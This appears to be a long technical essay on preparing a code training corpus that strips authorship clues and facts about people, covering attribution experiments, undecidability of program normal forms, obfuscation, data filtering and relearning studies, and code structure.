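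Other choices in these experiments make authors look harder to identify. Most of the classifiers learned from only 8 to 16 programs per person and relied on hand-designed features. When Meng and Miller switched to a neural network on the same data, accuracy rose from 59% to 71%. A large model trained on a whole corpus would have neither limitation. The experiments are also several years old, and current models are far better at analysing code.

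Averages can also hide large differences between people. Ali and colleagues found that accuracy averaged 82% in one test but fell as low as 50% in a single round. They were concerned that a classifier might wrongly name innocent people. This variation also matters to a programmer who wants to stay anonymous, because an average of 54% could include some people whom the classifier always recognizes and others whom it never does.

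### Optimized, stripped and without strings

The cleaning procedure in the previous section produces code that is optimized, stripped of symbols and free of readable strings. Neither Caliskan's team nor Ali's tested code with all three properties. Each team tested optimized programs that still had symbols and stripped programs compiled without optimization, and left the strings in both.

Ali and colleagues mention a 2021 system by Abuhamad and others that identified authors very accurately from decompiled code, even when the programs were optimized, stripped or obfuscated. They suspect it relied on error messages and other strings, which those treatments often leave unchanged, but couldn't check because neither the code nor the data was available.

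The replication allows a rough estimate of accuracy on optimized code without symbols or strings. For 20 authors and unoptimized code, accuracy was 68% when ndisasm read only code but the symbols remained, and 58% when the symbols were gone but ndisasm could still read the strings. Removing both should leave the classifier with less information than in either test, so accuracy would probably be below 58%. If optimization then lowered it by another 14 points, as it did when ndisasm read only code, accuracy would be about 44%, almost nine times the 5% expected from guessing. The estimate is loose because removing misleading features sometimes improves a classifier, and because groups of 20 authors differ so much.

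The work on basic blocks comes closest to a direct test. Meng and colleagues optimized their code, ignored the symbols and described each block mainly by its instructions and surroundings, and they still identified the author 65% of the time. The weakness of their study is overlap between projects, which the contest experiments don't have. Text and boilerplate are a much bigger problem in the contest experiments. Since the two kinds of study have different flaws and both identified authors far more often than chance, compiled instructions probably carry some individual style. How much they carry in a properly cleaned corpus is still unknown.

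A good test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could take programs by people who have each worked on several unrelated projects, compile them at O2, strip them and replace the strings. They would then train a modern neural network on some of each person's projects and test it on the others. Every tool would receive only the bytes that hold code. As a check, they could shuffle the authors' names and train again, which should bring the score down to chance. If the score stayed higher, some clue other than the author's style would still be affecting it.

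## Why no procedure gives every program a single standard form

No tool can convert every program to a normal form, in which any two equivalent programs become exactly the same text. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Normal forms do exist for some restricted kinds of program. Formatters, compilers and strippers each remove some differences between programmers and leave others, and a better tool could always remove a few more.

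### Why equivalence is undecidable

The proof starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If a function called `halts` could, a programmer could write a program that applies `halts` to itself and does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "it finishes" and stop if the answer was "it runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

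Now take any program P, together with its input, and write these two functions:

```python
def a(n):
    return 1 if finishes_within(P, n) else 0

def b(n):
    return 0
```

`finishes_within` runs P for at most n steps, so both functions always finish. If P runs forever, `a` returns 0 for every n and is equivalent to `b`. If P stops after 1,000 steps, `a(1000)` returns 1 and the two functions differ. A tool that could decide whether any two programs are equivalent would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such tool.

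If a procedure could put every program into a normal form, you could test whether `a` and `b` are equivalent by converting both and checking whether the two texts matched. In a mathematical sense every program does have a normal form, such as the shortest equivalent program, with ties broken alphabetically, but no procedure can find it for every program.

Functions like `a` also occur outside proofs. Consider a function that takes positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n above 2, and returns 1 if xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and 0 otherwise. It is equivalent to `return 0`, but proving this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. A normal-form tool would have to replace the function with `return 0` automatically.

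Adding more rewriting rules doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a finite list of safe rules, used forwards or backwards, could connect every pair of equivalent programs. A computer could then confirm any equivalence by trying ever longer chains of rules. To find out whether P finishes, you could run P while searching for a chain from `a` to `b`, and one of the two would eventually succeed. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) proves that, for any function, no finite set of rewrites leads from one program to all of its equivalents. It also notes that even a machine that could answer every halting question would be unable to decide equivalence.

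### The anonymity theorem

Horlboge and colleagues apply this to authorship. They define an attribution method as anything that takes a program and gives each candidate author a confidence between 0 and 1. A program is k-anonymous against a method if the true author gets the same confidence as at least k − 1 others and no single author has the highest confidence. It is universally k-anonymous if this holds for every attribution method. They prove that no procedure can turn every program into an equivalent one that is universally k-anonymous.

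The proof shows that anyone with such a procedure, called Y, could test whether a program by Alice is equivalent to one by Bob by running Y on both and comparing the results. If the programs are not equivalent, the results must differ, because Y never changes what a program does.

If the programs are equivalent, the results must be identical. Suppose they differed, and some fragment appeared in Alice's treated program but not in Bob's. An attribution method could then identify both authors correctly by outputting "Alice" whenever it found that fragment and "Bob" otherwise, although Y is supposed to defeat every method. The results therefore match exactly when the programs are equivalent, so Y would decide equivalence and cannot exist.

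The paper illustrates equivalence with four C functions that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The first repeatedly takes remainders, while another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. These two are equivalent only for positive numbers. If one number is zero, the first version returns the other number, but the subtracting version subtracts zero forever. A tool that merged them would therefore change what some programs do.

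### What the theorem assumes

"Every possible attribution method" is a stronger condition than the argument needs. It includes a method that ignores the code and always names Alice. The definition requires only that a method do at least as well as guessing, which this one does if every candidate wrote the same number of programs. No program is anonymous against this method, so universal anonymity, taken literally, is impossible even for a one-line program, for a reason unrelated to computability. The proof is more informative when read as a result about normal forms, showing that no procedure can remove every difference between equivalent programs.

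The attribution method in the proof also has an advantage over a real classifier, because it is designed for one pair of treated programs whose authors are already known. A real classifier has to learn from an author's other programs, so it can use only differences that recur. An odd fragment that survives in just one of Alice's programs identifies her in the proof but doesn't help the classifier. A corpus could therefore be far from a normal form and still reveal little about its authors. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real corpus reveals, such as the one in which retrained classifiers still got 53% right after the 13 rules were applied.

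The proof also assumes that Y is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same result for the same program. A randomized procedure would only need to produce each possible result with the same probability from Alice's program as from Bob's. But randomness alone doesn't get around the theorem. You could run the procedure on both programs repeatedly until a result from one matched a result from the other. A match would prove the programs equivalent, since the procedure preserves behaviour, and if they were equivalent, a match would eventually appear. This search could therefore confirm any equivalence, which the halting argument rules out.

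Limiting the programs helps more. If two programs always finish and take inputs of a fixed size, you can compare them by trying every input. The bus fare function takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. But if ages run from 0 to 150 and fares from 0 to 10,000 cents, there are only about 1.5 million inputs, which a computer can check in well under a second. A normal form is therefore possible in principle for bounded programs, and the obstacle is the time needed to compute it.

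Horlboge and colleagues respond to their theorem with a weaker goal, k-uncertainty, which only requires an attribution model's confidence values for the true author and the k − 1 closest candidates to lie within a small range. The score is 1 minus that range. If the confidence is 0.8 for the true author and 0.1 for each of the two closest candidates, the range is 0.7 and the score for k = 3 is 0.3.

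This score can mislead. On untreated code, with k = 5, it was 0.84 for the random forest and 0.26 for the neural network, although they identified authors about equally often. A classifier that spreads its confidence thinly over 30 people can score high and still usually rank the right person first.

### Normal forms for restricted programs

Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, have a well-known normal form. An ordered decision diagram tests the inputs one at a time, in a fixed order, and follows a branch for each answer. A tool simplifies the diagram by merging identical parts and deleting any test whose two branches lead to the same place. Once it can do neither, all equivalent formulas have the same diagram. For example, `x and (y or z)` and `(x and y) or (x and z)` both become:

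```
x?
├─ no:  false
└─ yes: y?
        ├─ yes: true
        └─ no:  z?
                ├─ yes: true
                └─ no:  false
```

A tool can convert any program with fixed-size inputs and a limited running time into diagrams like this, one for each bit of output. The main drawback is their size. For the formula `(a1 and b1) or (a2 and b2)`, continued up to `a20` and `b20`, a diagram that tests `a1`, `b1`, `a2`, `b2` and so on needs 40 tests, while one that tests all the `a` inputs first needs about two million. For multiplication, the diagrams grow exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order of the tests. Diagrams also contain no loops, functions or named intermediate results, so training on them would give a model little information about how people organize a computation.

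Other normal forms come from languages that rule out programs that never finish. The lambda calculus is a minimal language in which everything is a function, and a program runs by substituting arguments into function bodies. In strongly normalizing versions, a type system guarantees that the substitutions always end, and they produce the same final expression in whatever order they happen. If one programmer defines a helper called `half` and applies it to the fare, while another divides the fare by two directly, the two programs are identical after all the substitutions.

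However, Doubrovinski points out that these languages exclude general recursion and unbounded search, such as a loop that runs until it finds a match. Most existing software would need rewriting, and some of it couldn't be rewritten at all.

Even these normal forms can differ between equivalent programs. The functions `a` and `b` above always finish, and a strongly normalizing language with numbers and counted loops can express both. If `a` and `b` had the same normal form whenever they were equivalent, comparing their normal forms would solve the halting problem.

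Equality saturation works on a wider range of code but is only a partial method. An ordinary rewriting tool replaces one expression with another and discards the first, so the result can depend on the order in which it applies the rules, as it does with compiler passes. Equality saturation keeps all the versions in an E-graph, which groups equal expressions into classes and builds larger expressions from whole classes. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (Suciu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which an expression uses an operation f seven times and a rule allows each f to become g. The E-graph needs only four classes to represent all 128 versions.

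The tool applies its rules until nothing new appears, then chooses one version by some measure, such as length. If the rules work in both directions and the process ends, the result shows whether those rules make two expressions equal. If ties are also broken in a fixed way, the chosen version can serve as a normal form.

But the process may never end. Suciu and colleagues prove that no procedure can always tell whether it will end, even for a single starting expression. They also describe a condition on the rules that guarantees it ends on every input. A corpus developer could use only rules that meet this condition, or set a time limit and accept that some equal expressions will come out in different forms. Either way, the tool merges only programs that its rules connect, and rules about arithmetic will not connect two ways of sorting a list.

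### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Cryptographers have a method that hides the differences between equivalent programs without computing a normal form. It applies to circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of inputs and no loops. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, define an indistinguishability obfuscator as a randomized procedure O that rewrites a circuit, possibly making it larger, without changing its function. If two circuits C₁ and C₂ have the same size k and compute the same function, then every efficient test A must satisfy

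|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k)

The left side is the difference in how often the test outputs "1" for the two obfuscated circuits. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of k. α(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or 1 over any other power of k. In practice, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could identify which circuit they had noticeably better than by guessing.

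With unlimited time, an obfuscator could satisfy this definition by using a normal form. Barak and colleagues observe that it could output the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function, which would be identical for C₁ and C₂. But a fast way to put all equivalent circuits into one form would imply that P = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

An efficient obfuscator therefore has to rely on the observer's limited computing power. *The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator* (Volkovich, 2021) gives a simple proof that no efficient obfuscator can hide the difference from an observer with unlimited computing power unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, collapses. Most theorists don't expect it to collapse.

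An argument that Barak and colleagues make about watermarks also applies to authorship. A watermark is a hidden mark in a program, which a seller might use to identify the buyer. Suppose the mark doesn't change what the program does, and someone pads the unmarked program to the same size as the marked one and obfuscates both. A detector that still found the mark could tell the two apart, which the definition forbids. Coding style is a sort of accidental watermark, so obfuscation would hide it too. The guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, so a developer would have to pad every program to a common length to keep length from being a clue.

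Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build such an obfuscator for all circuits of reasonable size, given four well-studied assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Output size has been an obstacle to using one. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews how that size has fallen. For a formula of size s, one line of constructions produced output that grew as s^10.92, later reduced to s⁵. For a formula with 100 operations, s⁵ is ten billion. Newer methods produce output about twice the size of the original circuit, plus an overhead that depends on the circuit's depth, its input length and the level of security.

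Practical versions are still at an early stage. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one of the main bottlenecks, but a computationally heavy decryption step remains. *Machina iO*, a 2026 roadmap from the Ethereum research group PSE, sets a goal of obfuscating programs with 64 or more bits of input and lists the work as 10% complete. The bus fare function alone takes 64 bits of input.

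For programs that accept inputs of any length, undecidability limits what obfuscation can guarantee. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of obfuscation for such programs that is guaranteed to hide the difference between two programs only if a formal system, Cook's theory PV, can prove them equivalent.

Obfuscated code would make poor training data even if obfuscation took little compute. Training a model is an efficient procedure, so whatever the model learned from an obfuscated circuit would be almost the same if the developer had started from any other equivalent circuit of the same size. Obfuscation would therefore hide the choice of loop, the division into functions and the algorithm, which are much of what a programming model needs to learn. The model could still learn the function that the circuit computes, but it could learn that more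 easily from a table of inputs and outputs.

The efficient constructions use cryptography to hide a program's steps, so most of each file would look like random numbers. The definition doesn't require unreadable output, though, and the alphabetically first circuit might be instructive.

Obfuscation also protects only the author's identity. Anyone who runs the obfuscated bus fare function on ages from 0 to 100 will still find that the price changes at 5 and 65.

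### Is the choice of algorithm style or content?

Decision diagrams and indistinguishability obfuscation remove the programmer's algorithm along with everything else that doesn't affect the output. Compilers usually keep the algorithm, so insertion sort and selection sort stay different in machine code. Someone preparing a corpus has to decide whether the choice of algorithm is part of the author's style or something the model should learn.

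Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise rule can sort programs into groups that share an algorithm. One of their examples is finding the greatest common divisor, either by taking remainders or by repeated subtraction. Euclid used subtraction, but most mathematicians would call both methods Euclid's algorithm. For 1,000,000 and 3, however, the remainder method finishes in two rounds, while the other needs 333,335 subtractions.

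Whether two programs count as the same can also depend on the level of detail at which they are compared. On a very simple machine that writes numbers as tally marks, the natural way to find a remainder is to subtract repeatedly. Blass and colleagues point out that a version that takes remainders and one that subtracts repeatedly could then become the same program.

In another of their examples, Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by insertion and then merging the piles in pairs. This is mergesort if each pile holds one paper and insertion sort if a single pile holds them all. Each increase in pile size between those extremes, such as from four to five, seems like a minor detail. But for 1,000 papers in random order, insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons and mergesort fewer than 9,000. A tool that merged versions of "the same algorithm" would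 have to choose a pile size at which one algorithm becomes the other, and any choice would be arbitrary.

Whether two programs count as the same depends on the purpose. Blass and colleagues describe two ways to feed the output of one program into another. You can store the whole output first, which is fast but takes more memory, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which uses very little memory but can take far longer. If you have plenty of both time and memory, the difference is an implementation detail. If either is scarce, it determines whether the program is usable.

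*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm by the steps a program takes as it runs, so two functions can express the same algorithm even if their text differs. By that definition, insertion sort and selection sort would presumably count as different algorithms.

Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. A chain of rewrites turns one program into an equivalent one, and each rewrite must be safe for every program. A rewrite's complexity is the length of its shortest description. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rewrite in the chain, using the chain that keeps this value lowest. Renaming variables takes only a simple rewrite, while replacing one method with a very different one may require a complex rewrite.

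This fits the idea that style and content differ by degree. But a long chain of easy steps counts as no harder than its hardest step, so the distance between two versions of the exam method would stay small even if their pile sizes were far apart. Nobody can use the distance to sort a real corpus either, because Doubrovinski proves that for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can even estimate it to within a constant factor.

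For a technical corpus, a workable test is whether the choice changes anything a user of the program could measure. The choice between `for` and `while` doesn't affect speed, memory or output, so a tool can safely standardize it. Replacing insertion sort with selection sort changes the speed and can also change the output. Insertion sort keeps passengers of the same age in their original order when it sorts them by age, but the selection sort shown earlier may not.

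By this test, most choices of algorithm are content, even though they can also help identify the author. They probably help less in ordinary software than in contests, because many programmers call a library's sorting function, and that call does little to identify them.

Removing the clue could also remove useful training examples. If a tool replaced every sorting routine with mergesort, the training data would contain no examples of when insertion sort is better, such as on short or nearly sorted lists. It would also lose examples of techniques that programmers reuse elsewhere, such as inserting each new item directly into its sorted position.

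A normal form based on the shortest program could do more damage, because the shortest program for a problem is often one that tries every possibility. Doubrovinski mentions the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. A good algorithm solves it quickly, while a brute-force search gives the same answer but soon becomes too slow to be practical as the network grows. A tool that selected programs only by their output and length might well keep the brute-force version.

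## Deciding what to do about programs whose function describes people

Every treatment so far keeps a program's behaviour, so if that behaviour depends on facts about people, those facts stay in the corpus. For example, a tool may change how a program sorts passengers by age, but the treated program must still sort them by age.

This limit has an exact form. Let P be a program, T(P) the treated version, B(P) its behaviour and H the facts about people. Anyone with T(P) could in principle run it on every input and recover B(P). In terms of mutual information, the measure that Kumar and Garrabrant use,

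I(H; T(P)) ≥ I(H; B(P))

A perfect normal form would reduce the left side until it equals the right side, and no treatment that preserves behaviour can reduce it further. A model may still learn less than this limit, because it trains on the code without running it.

### Payroll, calendars and names

US federal law entitles most hourly workers to one and a half times their normal pay beyond 40 hours a week:

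```c
double pay(double hours, double rate) {
    if (hours <= 40) return hours * rate;
    return 40 * rate + (hours - 40) * rate * 1.5;
}
```

The compiled version of a payroll program compares a number with 40 and multiplies the excess by 1.5, which could also be an electricity tariff. If nearby code multiplies 7 by 24, a model could infer that the number measures time and that the higher rate starts after about a quarter of a week, but it would be much harder to infer that people get tired. Many payroll programs load tax rates from a separate file because the rates change often, so the compiled program doesn't contain them.

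Most programs also look up time zones in a shared external database, though some compile in a copy. That copy would show that clocks in most of the US change at 2 a.m. on a Sunday in March and another in November, and that Samoa skipped 30 December 2011. The leap-year rule mostly reflects astronomy, but a model could infer from the time zone data that some activity follows a seven-day cycle, which doesn't match any movement of the sun or moon, and that regions sometimes decide to change their clocks.

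Programs that match names often use Soundex, a method for finding names that sound alike. It keeps the first letter, skips vowels and turns most other letters into digits, so Smith and Smyth both become S530. The digits for A to Z fit in a short table, `01230120022455012623010202`, where 0 means "skip". B, F, P and V are all 1 because English speakers make those sounds with their lips. A model could infer from the table alone that the four letters are easy to confuse, but not that people have lips. Address code mostly checks formats, such as five digits for a US ZIP code, and these formats reveal more about postal services than about people.

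### Codecs fitted to eyes and ears

A codec compresses images or sound and restores them. JPEG encoders save space partly by discarding detail people are unlikely to see. The encoder splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a quantization table and rounds the result. CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the JPEG standard, gives two example tables based on measurements of what people can see. FFmpeg's *jpegquanttables.c File Reference* shows the brightness table as a constant array in widely used code.

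```
Brightness                          Colour
16  11  10  16  24  40  51  61      17  18  24  47  99  99  99  99
12  12  14  19  26  58  60  55      18  21  26  66  99  99  99  99
14  13  16  24  40  57  69  56      24  26  56  99  99  99  99  99
14  17  22  29  51  87  80  62      47  66  99  99  99  99  99  99
18  22  37  56  68 109 103  77      99  99  99  99  99  99  99  99
24  35  55  64  81 104 113  92      99  99  99  99  99  99  99  99
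49  64  78  87 103 121 120 101      99  99  99  99  99  99  99  99
72  92  95  98 112 100 103  99      99  99  99  99  99  99  99  99
```

The coarsest pattern is at the top left and the finest at the bottom right. The fifth pattern in the top row, for example, might have a strength of 40. With the brightness table, 40 divided by 24 rounds to 2, and the decoder restores it as 48. With the colour table, 40 divided by 99 rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears.

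A model could infer from these numbers that whoever receives the picture needs coarse detail more than fine detail, and brightness more than colour. But it might instead attribute the pattern to photographs themselves, which also tend to have weak fine detail. CCITT adds that halving every number usually makes the result almost indistinguishable from the original. The compiled table doesn't include this fact about eyesight.

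The tool that cleans strings could also corrupt the table. The table's last 23 bytes happen to be printable characters, `#7@Qhq\1@NWgyxeH\_bpdgc`, so the `strings` command would list them as text. If a tool replaced them with `x`, the codec would discard the wrong amount of detail.

Audio encoders describe people more directly. Many use a formula for the quietest tone a person can hear, such as this common approximation, where f is the frequency in thousands of hertz and the result is in decibels:

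3.64 f^−0.8 − 6.5 e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

The formula gives about 23 at 100 hertz, −5 at 3,300 hertz and 66 at 16,000 hertz. An encoder can discard any sound below these levels. A model that had learned what the formula does could infer the listener's hearing range and most sensitive pitch from a few constants, because 3,300 hertz has no special role in the physics of sound.

A developer who is willing to change behaviour could also set all 64 numbers in the table to the same value. The JPEG standard offers its tables only as examples, and each file carries the table that its decoder needs. The program would therefore still produce valid files, though the images would look worse at the same file size.

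### Code that ranks posts

Social media companies rank posts partly by predicting what each user will do. Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines the code that Twitter, now X, released in 2023. For each post, the system estimates the probability that a user will like it, reply to it and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Twitter stored the weights outside the code, so it had to publish them separately. It didn't release the trained models that estimate the probabilities.

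A much larger release in 2026 does include weighting parameters, according to *Business Standard*'s report *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release, lists some of these parameters in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. A like counts 0.708, a reply between two people who follow each other counts 20, and "not interested" counts −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August.

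Suppose a post has a 10% chance of getting a like, a 1% chance of getting such a reply and a 0.5% chance of being marked "not interested". These three add up to a score of 0.071 + 0.2 − 0.279, or slightly below zero. If X compiled the weights into the program, a model could infer that one event counts 28 times as much as another and that a third counts heavily against a post. Without names, it couldn't easily tell which event was the reply. The weights reflect X's goals as well as users' habits.

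The trained models are a bigger concern. Narayanan points out that two systems trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Most of the information about users is therefore in the trained parameters, which some programs include in their files. A developer should delete those parameters from the corpus even if they keep the surrounding code.

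### Selecting programs by function

Treatment can't remove what a program does, so a developer also has to choose which programs to include. A developer could keep numerical libraries, compilers, hardware drivers and solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of constraints, and drop user interfaces and business software. Recommendation, advertising and user-tracking code should be dropped first. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about systems that can predict what people will approve of, and the weight a recommender gives to "not interested" clicks is closer to such a prediction than an overtime rule in payroll software is.

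The developer has to classify the programs before cleaning them, because cleaning deletes the text that gives the most useful clues. *Automatically Categorising GitHub Repositories by Application Domain* (Zanartu, Treude and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier trained on project descriptions, README files, topic labels, programming languages and the names of top-level files and folders. At least 70% of the popular repositories it put in each category belonged there. At 70%, 300 of every 1,000 repositories the developer kept would belong in a different category.

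Current language models could probably do better by reading the README and some of the source code and answering a direct question, such as whether the program's output depends on facts about people. The libraries a program needs are another clue, even in stripped binaries. A program that loads GTK or Qt, two toolkits for drawing windows, almost certainly has a user interface. Someone should then check a random sample of the programs that passed.

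Zanartu and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much a developer would lose. Their 4,948 repositories, all popular on GitHub, had labels that an earlier team assigned by hand:

| Category | Share of repositories (%) |
|---|---|
| Web libraries and frameworks | 31 |
| Other libraries and frameworks | 29 |
| Software tools, such as compilers and package managers | 19 |
| Application software, such as browsers and text editors | 9 |
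| Documentation | 9 |
| System software, such as operating systems and databases | 4 |

Dropping web libraries, application software and documentation would remove 48% of the repositories. Keeping only tools and system software would remove 77%, and the developer would then want to add the numerical libraries back. These figures count repositories, not lines of code, and the sample leaves out the many unpopular projects, where applications may be more common. Filtering a compiled corpus could remove less, because it already excludes JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the languages that web libraries mostly use.

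Filtering by whole repository is also coarse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models without losing knowledge of biology. They argue that models can learn from short passages inside documents, so a filter that removes whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch them all. Similarly, a scientific library may contain one function that formats people's names. Deleting the function could break the code that calls it, so a developer can instead leave it in place and exclude it from the training loss, so that the model isn't trained to predict it.

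### Programs that are hard to classify

Much of an operating system's design assumes human users, even though it looks like a technical program. Linux records an owner for each file and separate permissions for the owner, a group and everyone else. In machine code, the permission checks compare ID numbers and test bits, and a model could infer from them that several parties share a machine and don't fully trust each other. Removing all such code would leave the model with little knowledge of computer security.

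As a compromise, a developer can build Linux with the option `CONFIG_MULTIUSER` turned off, so that the kernel has no separate users and every process runs as user 0. The developer can also leave out sound support and many of the drivers.

Drivers vary greatly in how much their code reflects facts about people. A network card driver has little to do with people. Linux's keyboard code, however, normally waits 250 milliseconds before repeating a held key, because people take time to lift a finger. Sound cards commonly take 44,100 samples a second, enough to capture the highest pitches people hear. Even compilers include code to deal with human error. When a programmer misspells a name, Clang looks for a similar one and suggests it.

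### Can a model combine the scattered facts?

One view is that such facts, even thousands of them, are far from a working model of people. A system that had learned about overtime, hearing and key presses still couldn't predict which line of a program a tired reviewer skips. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) offers some support. It tested models on questions such as who taught the father of A, where they had learned each link separately. The models learned to combine the links without writing out the steps only if they had a lot of training data. Models that write out their reasoning are less limited in this way.

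The opposing view is that a capable model can reconstruct what developers left out of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model identified the city as Paris and used this to answer other questions. But it had already trained on ordinary text about Paris. A model trained only on compiled code might work out where the city was without learning anything else about it.

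Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models from scratch, which is closer to the case of a filtered corpus. They trained chess models only on games without checks, then showed them a player's first check. Among the legal replies, the models gave the top rank to the move actually played 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. A harder test used pairs of positions where the legal move in one was illegal in the other. The models preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93 to 97% with ordinary training.

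Models recovered other skills less well. Marosi and Antal also trained a model on molecules written as text, but never trained it to predict the digit that closes a ring of atoms, and it gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004. A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on data from which 97% of the material on the programming language Rust had been removed, predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a model trained without viral proteins scored 0.116 lower than an unfiltered one on viral tests, measured as a correlation where 1 is perfect.

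None of these experiments tested knowledge of people. The chess result probably overstates the risk, because a model can learn most of what a player needs to answer a check from ordinary chess moves, but almost nothing about reviewers from a linear algebra library. A closer experiment would drop payroll programs and keep calendars and user interfaces.

Removing related material mattered in chess. When Marosi and Antal also stopped training a model on other positions where a move would expose the king, the rest of the games contributed 63% less to the missing skill. Removing random positions instead cut the contribution by 19% or 33%. Removing related text had a smaller effect in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). A model trained on Wikipedia without biology relearned the subject in 325 fine-tuning steps, and also removing medicine, chemistry and earth science raised this only to 350.

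Filtering seems to last better than removing knowledge afterwards. *DETER* (2026) describes it as substantially more durable, but warns that a filter only estimates what a model will learn from the remaining data. In the chess experiments, models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

But even a model that never learned a skill can pick it up with little training. The filtered Rust model closed half its gap with 2.1% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In chess, the amount needed fell as the models improved. Imperfect filters also make relearning easier. Chess models that had trained on 3% of the withheld moves later needed a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models that had trained on none. If the same is true of modeling humans, a developer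 who fine-tunes the finished system on conversations or reviewers' ratings could restore much of what the selection had kept out.

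## What program structure reveals about human mental limits

Even in a corpus of purely technical programs, human programmers divided their code into pieces that other people could understand. The size and arrangement of these pieces might let a model infer how much a programmer can keep in mind at once.

### Writing for a limited mind

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can hold and use at once. Several common features of code seem to suit this limit. A reader can follow a short function without remembering much, and shallow nesting reduces the number of conditions to keep track of. Readers can recognize a familiar idiom, such as a loop that counts from 0 to n − 1, at a glance. Once someone has written a function that calculates a bus fare from a passenger's age, a programmer adding up a family's fares can use it without thinking about ages.

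Dijkstra's 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* is a classic statement of this view. He said that a competent programmer is aware of "the strictly limited size of his own skull" and so avoids clever tricks. Two programs for the same task can differ enormously in how hard they are to understand, and Dijkstra wanted people to write only the manageable ones. The main tool for this is abstraction, which lets a short argument cover a huge number of cases. Dijkstra thought that with good abstractions, the effort of understanding a program need only grow in proportion to its length.

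*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. In the first design, each processing step is a module, and all the modules depend on how the text is stored. In the second, one module hides how the text is stored, and the others call it to get characters. Changing the storage method requires changes to every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas expected three benefits from modules. Separate groups could work at the same time, the program would be easier to change, and people could study it one piece at a time, which is the only benefit directly about what a reader can understand.

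Conway's law, from *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968), holds that an organization produces designs that copy its own communication structure. Two parts of a system can work together only if the people who made them agreed on an interface, so connections in the system match connections between people. In Conway's example, a company assigned five people to write a compiler for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

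That is only an anecdote, but Softpanorama mentions Harvard Business School research which found that distributed teams tend to make more modular products. If Conway's law holds, a program's structure contains information about who in the group talked to whom, even if no individual's style remains.

### How predictable code is

Repeated idioms are the easiest of these features to measure. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle and colleagues (2012) trained simple language models, which predict each token from the few before it, on English texts and on ten Java projects with the comments removed. A token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits and one with a probability of 1/256 has a surprisal of 8 bits. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the tokens in a text.

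For English, the cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits without context to just under 8 when the model used the preceding words. For Java, it was much lower, sometimes below 2 bits.

Java's strict grammar can't explain all of this regularity. A model trained on one Java project always predicted that project better than the other nine, although all ten use the same grammar. However, the researchers chose their test lines at random, so many came from files the model had partly trained on, which would exaggerate the difference.

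In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) tried to separate the effects of grammar and writers' choices on how predictable code and English are. They gave a neural network the parse tree of each text, so that it only had to predict the words or symbols that filled the tree. A typical Java token was about 3.4 bits more predictable than an English one without the trees, but only about 0.9 bits more predictable with them. Grammar therefore explains roughly three quarters of the gap, and programmers' choices may explain some of the rest.

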